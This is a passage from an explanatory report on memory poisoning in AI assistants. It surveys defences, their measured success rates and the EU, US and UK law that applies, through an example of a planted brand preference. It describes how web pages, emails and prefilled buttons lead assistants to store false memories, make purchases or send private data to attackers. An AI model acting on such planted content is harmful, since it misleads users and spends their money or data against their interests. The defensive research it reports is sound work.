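| A plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
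| An invented record of a successful task | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| An extra step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

Hermes has looser rules than OpenClaw for saving to memory, and it loads its memory into every session. OpenClaw looks up saved entries only when it calls a search tool. Stricter memory rules can therefore protect a user considerably, even if the model stays the same.

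Dash and colleagues also tested four defences designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, asks a large language model to look for injected instructions. It detected 84.4% of the attacks with recognisable signals but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary information. When Torres and colleagues ran the same method with ChatGPT, it detected 85% of attacks phrased as orders and 6% of those phrased as polite statements. PIGuard, a smaller detector, improved only from 38.3% to 47.7% after training on memory attacks, and an adapted version of PromptArmor did slightly worse than the original.

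These detectors look for text written to command the assistant. "Ruth prefers brand X" contains no command, and its wording doesn't show whether it is true or whether a stranger wrote it. To stop a false claim like this, the system must check where it came from and whether that source is allowed to provide Ruth's preferences.

### Before saving: source labels and approval

An assistant has to keep source labels when it summarises. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, found that models often rewrite web page content as if it were the user's own history. A page that praises brand X can thus become a memory that Ruth likes brand X. In their tests based on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks with planted instructions, models did this in about 96% to 100% of cases.

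Their solution is to have the platform record the source outside the text, where the model can't change it. A claim then has no more authority than its least trusted source:

authority(claim) ≤ min(authority of its sources)

If a note about oat drinks draws on both Ruth's message and a forum post, it has only the forum post's authority until Ruth confirms it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) also separates what the user said from what the assistant said. This would help because memory managers can pick up a planted claim from the assistant's reply.

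*MemLineage* (2026) adds a digital signature to each memory and links it to the entries it came from. Each check takes less than a millisecond, but the tests used a scripted attacker and no real language model. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* objects that MemLineage never lets legitimate outside information lead to an action.

A stricter rule bans saving anything from outside content. This would keep a false preference in a document out of memory, but the assistant couldn't learn Ruth's usual supermarket from order confirmations in her inbox. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a compromise in which outside content stays in a separate store until the system converts it into a limited kind of entry with little authority. The assistant could record the supermarket in a fixed field but couldn't save a paragraph of advice from a website. This makes memory less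 expressive, a tradeoff acknowledged in the paper.

The third safeguard is to ask the user before saving. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, distinguish approving an action from endorsing data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve each one or endorse the email once, after which the agent treats it as trusted. Their agent, which chooses when to ask for endorsement, needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than an earlier secure design. But the researchers assumed users would approve legitimate actions and did not test whether they would spot a bad one.

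Endorsing a whole page can let false claims into memory. If Ruth endorses a recipe because she wants its ingredients, she also endorses the sentence about brand X. Asking her to approve one proposed memory at a time, with its source shown, would take more of her time but give her a better chance of catching the false claim.

### Before retrieving: topic, age and trust

A topic limit would keep brand X out of Ruth's swimming plans, but the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues suggest it would not keep the brand out of her grocery order.

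Age limits reduce how long a false memory can do harm. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists expiry among the safeguards that agent memory should have, as databases and file systems do. Only Ruth's own confirmation should extend a memory's limit. If every retrieval extended it, the false preference would last as long as she kept ordering oat drinks. Even then, a uniform limit could delete the memory of her vegetarian diet because she hasn't mentioned it for a year. CAPTURE avoids this by letting lasting preferences fade more slowly than passing ones.

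A system can also check whether each memory looks trustworthy just before using it. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested such a filter without an attack on half of LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations with questions about them. The filter withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 sampled removals found good reason for only 2, and found that another 26 removed memories relevant to the question.

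Yet answers did not become measurably less accurate, because most questions could be answered without the missing memory. Accuracy changed by +0.6 percentage points, with a likely range of −2.6 to +3.8. For Ruth, though, a wrongly withheld memory could be the one about her diet. The filter received only a short memory, without the question or the original message. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, but he did not test this or measure how many attacks the filter would catch.

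Bhowmik also tested a rule that blocked anything the user had not said. The test treated every message as the user's, so the rule never blocked anything and had no downside. Whether it would have one for an assistant that reads Ruth's mail is still unknown.

### Before acting: information, orders and fresh approval

An assistant can treat its memories as information rather than orders. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen does this for memories from untrusted sources, while a trusted instruction such as Ruth's "always give me vegetarian recipes" can stay. This helps against a saved order to recommend brand X. But a false preference isn't an order, so the assistant will still consider it along with Ruth's real preferences.

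How an agent interprets its memories also affects how often it acts on planted ones. ExpeL, which stores past tasks as examples, acted on GhostWriter's planted memories less often than the other agents did, in 28% to 63% of cases depending on the model. But it followed ordinary injected instructions 92% of the time, so this design isn't safer overall.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues limit what each memory can authorise. In their system, the assistant can use content from outside sources to support reading, but it needs the user's recorded confirmation for purchases, messages and password changes. Without a defence, one model's memories led to unauthorised actions in 93.3% of the synthetic tests. With the rule, none of the tested attacks succeeded, and actions the user had confirmed still worked.

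The zero follows largely from the design, because the rule refuses every unconfirmed risky action and the main tests supplied correct labels. The result shows that the rule can work as written, but not that a real product would label everything correctly. The rule also doesn't restrict recommendations, so brand X could still top Ruth's shortlist.

Requiring the user's approval for payments or data sharing is useful only if the request shows what memory contributed. In GhostWriter's address attack, a screen with only the question "Send to your colleague?" would not reveal the attack. The user would have a reason to check if the screen also showed the new address and that it came from an outside email.

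### Information-flow control and CaMeL

Information-flow control applies the same idea to everything an agent handles. It labels data by how trusted or confidential it is and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. When trusted and untrusted data are combined, the result is labeled untrusted.

CaMeL, published in 2025, is a well-known example. It divides the work between two language models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. One model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes a program setting out the steps. The other reads web pages and emails but cannot use tools. A separate layer of software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before the agent uses a tool.

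Suppose Ruth asks such an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe. The program opens the page, extracts the ingredients and puts them in a basket. Text on the page can't add a step that saves a preference to memory, but if the recipe lists brand X oat drink, brand X goes into the basket. CaMeL can block this only with a rule about which data may determine a purchase, and a simple ban on web content would also block the other ingredients, such as flour.

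*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while performing comparably on ordinary tasks, but Kolluri and colleagues report that such designs complete up to 30% fewer tasks. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it lets the unprotected agent act without approval, whereas real products often ask before consequential actions.

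These designs were built for a single task, and labels can disappear when the agent saves a result for later. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) keeps the labels in memory. In its example, an agent saves an invoice with an attacker's account number, and the user asks it to pay the invoice the next day. SPA keeps the invoice's label and shows the planning model only a description of the invoice, so hidden text can't change the plan. It also checks whether untrusted data would determine the payment.

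SPA reduced attack success to 0% on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a version with several requests in a row. But the label checks also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed. On AgentDojo it fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and on the longer version it fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from refusing plans in which outside data led to an important action, such as paying a genuine invoice. A provider that wants this protection therefore also needs a convenient way for users to approve exceptions.

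Protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent included a summary containing planted text in another's instructions. The second agent treated its instructions as trusted and emailed private data to the attacker. On their wider benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, and sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced this to 0.0%. An assistant that pastes saved memories into the planning model's instructions could be vulnerable in the same way.

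Labels tend to become stricter over time, a problem known as label creep. If Ruth discusses dinner while her agent reads a forum, a cautious system might label everything it saves from that session as untrusted, including her own choices. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how restrictive labels spread among groups of agents. Connecting agents directly and limiting sensitive tools to a few of them reduced the spread but couldn't prevent it. This supports the case for user confirmation, but the simulation used no language models and had no way to remove a label, so it doesn't predict how much usefulness a real assistant would lose.

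### Memory lists, deletion and rollback

Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot can spot a strange entry on their memory pages, but they are less likely to notice a planted preference that seems plausible, especially if a summary omits it.

None of the attack studies in the previous sections measured how often real users open these pages. A report like the one that exposed most of MemGhost's false memories would help only if Ruth asked for it, and she has little reason to ask when her grocery list looks normal. A notice that appears when a memory is saved, like the one in Rehberger's Gemini demonstration, doesn't depend on her remembering to look.

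If Ruth deletes a false entry, copies of it or conclusions drawn from it may remain. Rollback, which restores memory to an earlier state, can remove these too. But if an attacker planted the entry in March and Ruth finds it in June, a full rollback would also erase three months of genuine changes. The links between entries in MemLineage could in principle help a system remove only what came from the false entry.

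*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* also notes that tamper-evident records can reveal that an entry has changed but not that its content is harmful, and that removing a memory becomes harder once an agent has passed it to other agents. Rolling back memory also can't reverse a purchase.

### Which safeguards would stop brand X

Suppose a recipe page plants the statement that Ruth prefers brand X, and she later asks for an oat drink.

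| Safeguard | Effect on the false preference | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | May catch an order to save it | A plain claim |
| No saving from outside content | Stops it | Text she pastes in, or a prefilled link she clicks |
| Approval of each new memory | Stops it if she reads the request | Entries she approves without reading |
| Topic limit | Keeps it out of unrelated conversations | Her oat drink order |
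| Expiry | Ends its effect eventually | Every order until then |
| Treating memories as information | Little, because it isn't an order | The recommendation |
| Fresh approval for purchases | Stops the purchase if she notices the brand | The biased shortlist |
| Memory list and deletion | Removes it once she finds it | Everything bought before then |

Only the ban on outside content would keep the preference out of memory without Ruth's help, but it would also prevent the assistant from learning much that is useful. A less drastic option is to record the source in the memory. The assistant could save "a recipe page recommends brand X", which is true, and ask Ruth before turning it into a statement about her. If she never answers, the assistant can still consider the page's advice when comparing products, but it has no reason to treat brand X as her choice.

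## European Union law

Suppose the maker of brand X planted the false preference with a "Summarize with AI" button, and Ruth's assistant stored it and later ordered her a carton that cost more than its rival and suited her less. EU law deals separately with what the company did, what the assistant's provider failed to prevent and what Ruth can recover. No EU court or regulator appears to have decided such a case, so the outcome depends on laws that legislators mostly wrote for other problems.

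### The company: a hidden sales practice

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits the company's conduct best. It covers how businesses, including those outside the EU that target people inside it, treat consumers before, during and after a sale. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a "general safety net".

Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the general test for unfair practices as the proposal restates it. A practice is unfair if it falls short of the care and good faith that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader and distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. A business can also mislead by omission, for instance by hiding the commercial purpose of what it does.

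The button probably fails this test, because it hides its commercial purpose from Ruth. An authority wouldn't have to prove that any particular shopper bought the wrong drink, because a likely effect is enough. It would still need evidence that the effect is likely, and nobody has yet published any for these buttons. The full-attack rates that Pulipaka and colleagues measured would help, although they come from tests of hidden text in documents.

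It is harder to say whose decision the company distorted. The directive protects the consumer's "transactional decision", and Ruth makes one if she approves the basket. If her agent buys without asking, a court would have to treat the agent's choice as hers or look at her earlier decision to let the agent choose. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice read the term broadly enough to include a decision to enter a shop. That reading favours Ruth, although the case was about a human shopper.

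National authorities enforce these rules. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The directive applies only to traders, so it wouldn't cover a former partner who planted false facts out of spite.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

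Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and has four conditions:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
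- A person therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken, and it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The company may not meet the ban's first condition. The act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and the maker of brand X has no authority over Ruth's assistant. It only supplied one piece of text that the assistant read. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the Commission's guidelines on the ban are also meant for providers and deployers. A court could hold that a company uses an assistant when it makes the assistant advertise for it, but that would stretch the definition.

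A company that used a language model to write its hostile emails, as the MemGhost researchers did, would be in a different position because it would control that model. But the emails would still deceive the assistant, and the ban covers techniques that affect people's decisions. Here too, it is unsettled whether deceiving a person's assistant counts as deceiving that person.

A further obstacle is that the harm must be significant. Under the Commission's guidelines, harm can be financial, but paying 40 cents too much for a carton is not significant. Losing one's savings on a worthless cryptocurrency because of a planted recommendation might be. The ban also covers harm to groups, so an authority might try to add up small losses across thousands of shoppers. The guidelines list scale as a relevant factor, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the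 guidelines are not binding.

The assistant's provider did put the system on the market, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply without intent to manipulate. But the act's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain its purpose, make some allowance for outside factors that a provider couldn't reasonably foresee or mitigate. Since Microsoft's report, providers can hardly call planted memories unforeseeable. It would still be odd to say that an assistant that was itself misled uses deceptive techniques, so the ban is a poor fit for the provider as well.

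### Illegal data interference

Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish certain attacks on information systems. One is illegal data interference, which includes intentionally deleting, damaging or altering computer data without right. Member states may leave minor cases unpunished, but the maximum sentence for other cases must be at least two years in prison. Companies can also be liable.

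The company acted intentionally, because the link contains its instruction. Whether it acted without right depends on what Ruth's click authorised. The company could argue that she sent the request herself. She could answer that she agreed to a summary and did not know the request contained anything else.

It is also uncertain whether adding a line counts as altering data. The directive lists "inputting" data under the separate offence of disrupting a system, but not under data interference. A defence lawyer could argue that legislators left it out on purpose. A prosecutor could reply that a new line alters the file that contains it. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if the assistant had overwritten Ruth's preference for brand Y.

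Planting one false preference for an oat drink would probably be a minor case. Planting the same entry in thousands of profiles, or planting an instruction to delete a user's memories, as Rehberger did in ChatGPT, would be more serious. Each country defines the offence in its own criminal code, so the same act could be treated differently in Germany and Spain.

### The provider: accuracy, security and correction

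The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a cloud service such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that is normally the provider. If a user runs an agent such as OpenClaw on their own computer and keeps its memory files there, the developer may never handle those files, in which case it would not have a controller's duties for them.

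"Ruth prefers brand X" is personal data even though it is false. The controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for. A false entry is therefore not automatically an infringement. A provider that records the source of each memory can more easily show that it took reasonable steps.

The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The Court of Justice applied this duty in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), after hackers took personal data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate.

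This burden of proof could help Ruth. The optimised warning that Pulipaka and colleagues tested kept out most planted facts, so a provider with no comparable protection would have to explain why it had none. The provider could reply that the warning was brittle and would also limit what the assistant learns. Nobody has yet tested how much security a provider may give up to keep its assistant useful.

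Under the GDPR, Ruth can require the provider to correct or erase the entry, and the provider normally has to act within a month. She also has a right to a copy of her data and to any information the provider has recorded about the source of data that didn't come from her. A high-level memory summary that omits details would not fully answer such a request. This right also covers conclusions the provider has drawn about her, which matters when the provider deletes a planted line but keeps an inference made from it.

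### Is a planted memory a personal data breach?

Under the GDPR, a data breach includes a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful alteration of personal data, as well as leaks. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, calls such alteration an "integrity breach".

If a stranger's email makes an assistant replace brand Y with brand X, the email has clearly altered the data. If it only adds a line, the alteration is less clear because the older data remain unchanged. However, a forged allergy in a patient's medical file would be an obvious integrity problem even if the file had listed no allergies before, and the same reasoning applies to a line added to Ruth's profile.

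The provider's better defence is that nothing breached its security. When Ruth clicks the button, the request comes from her own logged-in account, and the assistant processes it as designed. This defence is weaker for a MemGhost email, where an outsider changes a memory store without permission. It could also fail for the button, because an assistant that can't distinguish a prefilled request from one that Ruth typed arguably has a security weakness. OpenAI classified Rehberger's report of false memories as a "model safety" issue rather than a security one, but that classification doesn't determine whether there was a breach in law.

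If planting false data counts as a personal data breach, the controller must document it. The controller must also report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected. A planted preference for an oat drink would probably only need to be documented. An invented illness or debt could require a report, especially if the assistant used it to give medical or financial advice. In many cases, though, the provider won't know that false data was planted.

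Proposed changes to the GDPR would make such reports rarer. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the negotiating position that EU governments agreed in the Council on 21 October 2026 would require controllers to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would give them 96 hours to do so. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so the 72-hour rule still applied.

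The Council text would also make it easier to process personal data for AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports criticism from the privacy group noyb that companies could generally rely on a presumed "legitimate interest" instead of consent. The critics also expect many pseudonymous identifiers, such as tracking IDs, to fall outside the law. Lewis Silkin, however, describes the new wording as a clarification that keeps the present definition of personal data. This dispute matters little for a profile attached to Ruth's own account, because the provider knows whose it is. A false entry in that profile would still be inaccurate even if the provider had permission to process her data.

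### Why the AI Act's security duty doesn't reach an ordinary assistant

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be protected against data poisoning. Legislators reserved the heaviest technical duties for these systems because they could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems are those used in listed areas, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and those in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 15 therefore covers a personal assistant only if it falls into one of these categories.

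An assistant that orders groceries is in neither group. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the EU's AI Act Service Desk classifies agents by risk in broadly the same way as other AI systems, so the ability to act doesn't make an assistant high-risk. Profiling its user doesn't either, unless the system also has one of the listed uses. The same assistant could become high-risk if an employer used it to screen job applicants.

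In Article 15 of the AI Act, "data poisoning" means manipulating the data used to train a model. The term doesn't cover a planted memory, which leaves the trained model unchanged. But the article also requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change a system's output, and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. These requirements could cover a planted memory in a high-risk assistant.

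The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the law's adoption to 29 June 2026. These duties wouldn't cover Ruth's shopping assistant. A separate cybersecurity duty applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it protects the model and its physical infrastructure, not what an assistant remembers about one user.

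### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act may apply more directly. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network, including an assistant's phone or desktop app, whether or not they are high-risk. The assistant's memory on the provider's servers counts as part of the product if the provider is responsible for the memory software and the app needs it to perform one of its functions. The act probably doesn't cover assistants that people use only through a website, or open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

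Manufacturers must protect stored data against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user" and report any corruption. Unlike the AI Act's definition of data poisoning, this wording fits a planted memory well. It covers a line planted by a stranger's email, although the company behind a button could again argue that Ruth authorised the change by clicking. The practical steps required depend on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks.

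This duty starts on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but it's unclear whether a language model's tendency to treat a web page's content as true counts as a vulnerability under the act. The act itself doesn't give Ruth a claim for compensation.

### What Ruth could recover

Ruth's easiest remedy may come from general consumer law, which usually lets consumers return goods they bought online within 14 days without giving a reason.

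| Legal route | Against whom | What she could get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of withdrawal | The shop | Her money back | Exceptions for some groceries; she may have to pay for the return |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Mainly the maker of brand X | Compensation, or where relevant a lower price or an end to the contract | Proving that the planted entry caused the purchase; national rules vary |
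| GDPR | The provider | Compensation for financial or non-financial damage | Proving an infringement, damage and a link between them |
| Digital Content Directive | The provider | A repaired service, a lower subscription price or an end to the contract | Showing that the assistant was less secure than she could reasonably expect |
| Product Liability Directive | The software's manufacturer | Compensation for injury, damaged property or corrupted data | A bad bargain is not on this list |

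The right of withdrawal would help Ruth more with a coffee machine than with a carton of oat drink, and she would have to notice the problem within two weeks. The other routes require evidence about the planted entry. She could request her data from the provider before deleting the entry, since deletion might destroy the best evidence of where it came from.

An infringement of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation only if it caused damage, as the Court of Justice ruled in *Österreichische Post* (2023). The court also rejected any minimum level of seriousness, so a small loss can count. But the false preference in the earlier invented example cost Ruth about €5 a year, and nobody would sue over that alone. The EU's rules on representative actions let a qualified consumer organisation bring one case for many people. This suits a claim against a company that planted the same line in thousands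 of profiles, provided the organisation can identify the people affected.

### A defective product and a third party's interference

The European Parliament and Council's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not at fault. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

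That date is hard to apply to an assistant that its provider has updated for years. The recitals treat substantially modified software as newly placed on the market at the time of the modification. A new memory system might count as a substantial modification, but a routine repair would not. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to an older assistant that has changed little, though it was never clear how far that directive covered software.

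A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can take into account cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after release. An assistant that lets any web page rewrite its memory could therefore be defective. The provider might not be able to defend itself by showing that the defect appeared after release, because it still controls the software through updates.

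The provider also could not avoid liability by blaming the maker of brand X. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person. The recitals' example is a third party who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The provider might then recover some of the money from brand X's maker under national law. Ruth must still prove the defect, though the directive lets courts presume one in some situations, such as when the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court ordered it to disclose. Her own carelessness can reduce her compensation.

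Her main difficulty is that the oat drink was overpriced but safe for her to drink, so she lost only money. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that she doesn't use for professional purposes. Its recitals state that purely economic loss doesn't by itself trigger liability.

Her one remaining argument is that the planted line corrupted her data. The directive compensates financial losses that result from the kinds of damage it covers, so she could try to claim the extra price if it resulted from the corrupted profile. A court would probably be reluctant to agree, since this would allow recovery of purely economic loss, which the directive otherwise excludes. Restoring the data also costs her nothing if she can delete the line, so there may be no loss from the corruption itself.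 The rules are too new for any court to have settled this.

The answer changes if the purchase injures her. Suppose Ruth is allergic to hazelnuts, and the planted preference was for brand X's hazelnut version. If the assistant's defect led to the order and the drink made her ill, her illness is a kind of damage that the directive covers. She would have to show that the defect caused the illness, and the provider could argue that she should have read the carton.

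### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add rules for online interfaces and AI agents. Parliament and the Council had not taken positions by late November, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that there was no timetable. If Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, the rules will apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

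Article 26 would require an agent that makes contracts to let its user choose, on first use, whether to confirm every purchase, confirm only certain purchases based on criteria such as a maximum price, or let the agent buy freely. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) highlights a further rule for conflicts of interest. If the provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the user to confirm, whatever setting she chose.

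A company that plants a preference pays the provider nothing, so the agent would have no payment to disclose and could go ahead without asking Ruth. If she had chosen to confirm everything, she would see key information about the contract, but not necessarily the saved preference that led to it.

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A button labelled "Summarize with AI" that also changes the memory of Ruth's assistant might well fall under this ban, because she clicks it herself. William Fry points out that the proposal does not address sellers who manipulate the agent itself, for example through instructions hidden on a product page. The general rules might cover them, but only if an agent's decision counts as the consumer's, which is also unclear under the present directive.

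Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. According to Jones Day, these are cases that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, covering two-thirds of the EU's population. Consumers would keep their right to bring claims, and courts could order a company to disclose how it designed an online practice. Disclosure could help Ruth if the company had since removed the instruction from its button. But the proposal leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so 27 legal systems would still determine who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

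## Law in the United States and the United Kingdom

Suppose Ruth lives in the United States and the same button makes her assistant store a preference for brand X and buy a carton. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer agency, could act over the button's label alone, without settling whether an agent's choice counts as the consumer's own, the question that makes EU law uncertain here. But Ruth can't sue under the FTC's statute, and no general US rule lets her return an online order. The United Kingdom kept most of the EU's consumer and data-protection rules when it left, and it also has an older computer-crime law that fits planted data unusually well. No court in either country appears to have applied these laws to a planted memory.

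### The company: deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices or conduct. The label "Summarize with AI" leaves out the request to change the assistant's memory. If people wouldn't click the button knowing about that request, the omission affects their choices, and the FTC could argue that the company misled Ruth herself when she clicked.

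Microsoft compares planted instructions to adware, which the FTC has acted against in the United States. In 2006 the adware company Zango agreed to give up $3 million after the FTC alleged that it had put its software on people's computers without proper notice or consent. In 2009 Sears settled a case about software that tracked nearly everything its users did online, which the retailer had disclosed only deep inside a long licence agreement. An instruction in the encoded web address behind a button is at least as hard to find as that disclosure. The parallel is limited because both cases settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory, and because both programs did far more than add a line of text.

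Unfairness is harder to prove. The injury must be substantial, not reasonably avoidable by consumers, and not outweighed by benefits. Ruth can hardly avoid an injury she can't see, but hers is only 40 cents a carton. The FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so it would need to know how many profiles the company had reached.

The same test matters for the people who supply the buttons. The FTC once issued an order penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recounts that Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, dissented on the grounds that a company should not be penalised for a tool with many purposes merely because others might misuse it, and that the FTC later cancelled the order. The maker of a general link generator could use that argument, but it would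 be weaker for a seller whose template already contains the request to remember the brand.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to get refunds. Ruth might do better under state law. California lets consumers sue over unfair competition if they lost money, and its supreme court held in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) that paying for a product because of a false label counts as losing money. She would still have to prove that the planted entry led to the purchase.

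The maker of brand Y could sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which also covers false advertising. *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) limits such suits to claimants whose sales or reputation suffered, so Ruth could not sue. The false statement must also describe goods, services or commercial activities. "Ruth prefers brand X" is false, but it describes Ruth, and a court might find "trusted source" too vague to be true or false. Prompts that put whole advertisements into memory, including product features, are more likely to support a claim. The maker would also have to show that the statement reached a substantial part of the market and reduced its sales.

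### Damage without authorization

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal hacking law. One of its offences requires no break-in and applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization to a protected computer. Practically every computer on the internet counts as a protected computer. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

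A prefilled link transmits information, and the company intends the resulting change to Ruth's profile. It is unclear whether one false line impairs the profile's integrity, because she can still use the rest of it but can no longer rely on it to describe her accurately. As under EU law, the two sides could dispute what her click authorised. In this offence, though, "without authorization" applies to the damage, so her permission to send the request wouldn't necessarily authorise the damage it caused.

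In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court treated unauthorised access and damage as separate questions. A union had flooded a building company with calls and emails. The court held that this wasn't unauthorised access, since anyone may call or write to the company, but it let the claim for damage proceed because the messages had kept the company from using its systems. By the same reasoning, a stranger might be allowed to email Ruth's agent but not to corrupt its memory. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a planted preference doesn't stop the agent from working.

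A claim based on access looks weaker since the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that shops on Amazon for its user. According to The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

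The Ninth Circuit lifted the order that had kept Perplexity's assistant off Amazon. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges regarded the assistant as a tool and worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. They expressly left open claims under other laws, including tort claims. The court let its ruling stand in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 1 December, a judge narrowed Amazon's amended lawsuit but let its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

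If the user of a tool is the one who gains access, then Ruth, not the maker of brand X, accesses the assistant's servers when she clicks. A court could distinguish her case from Perplexity's because Ruth, unlike Perplexity's customers, didn't know what she was asking for.

A private claimant must then show loss, in most cases at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes costs such as investigating the incident and restoring data, plus consequential losses from an interruption of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read these definitions as concerned with technological harm, such as corrupted files. An overpriced carton isn't that kind of harm, and deleting the line costs Ruth nothing. Her provider is a more plausible claimant. If it had to check 20,000 profiles at a hypothetical 50 cents each, it would spend $10,000. The $5,000 minimum doesn't apply if the conduct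 injured someone or impaired medical care, so an invented illness that changed a patient's treatment could support a claim for a smaller loss.

California's computer-crime law fits planted data better. It expressly covers someone who knowingly accesses a computer and without permission "adds" data, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. It lets the owner of the data sue for damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum. The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's claim under this law too, but it described the question as who is accessing the computer "or causing the access". The company that wrote the link arguably caused the access.

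### The provider: security, steering and the FTC inquiry

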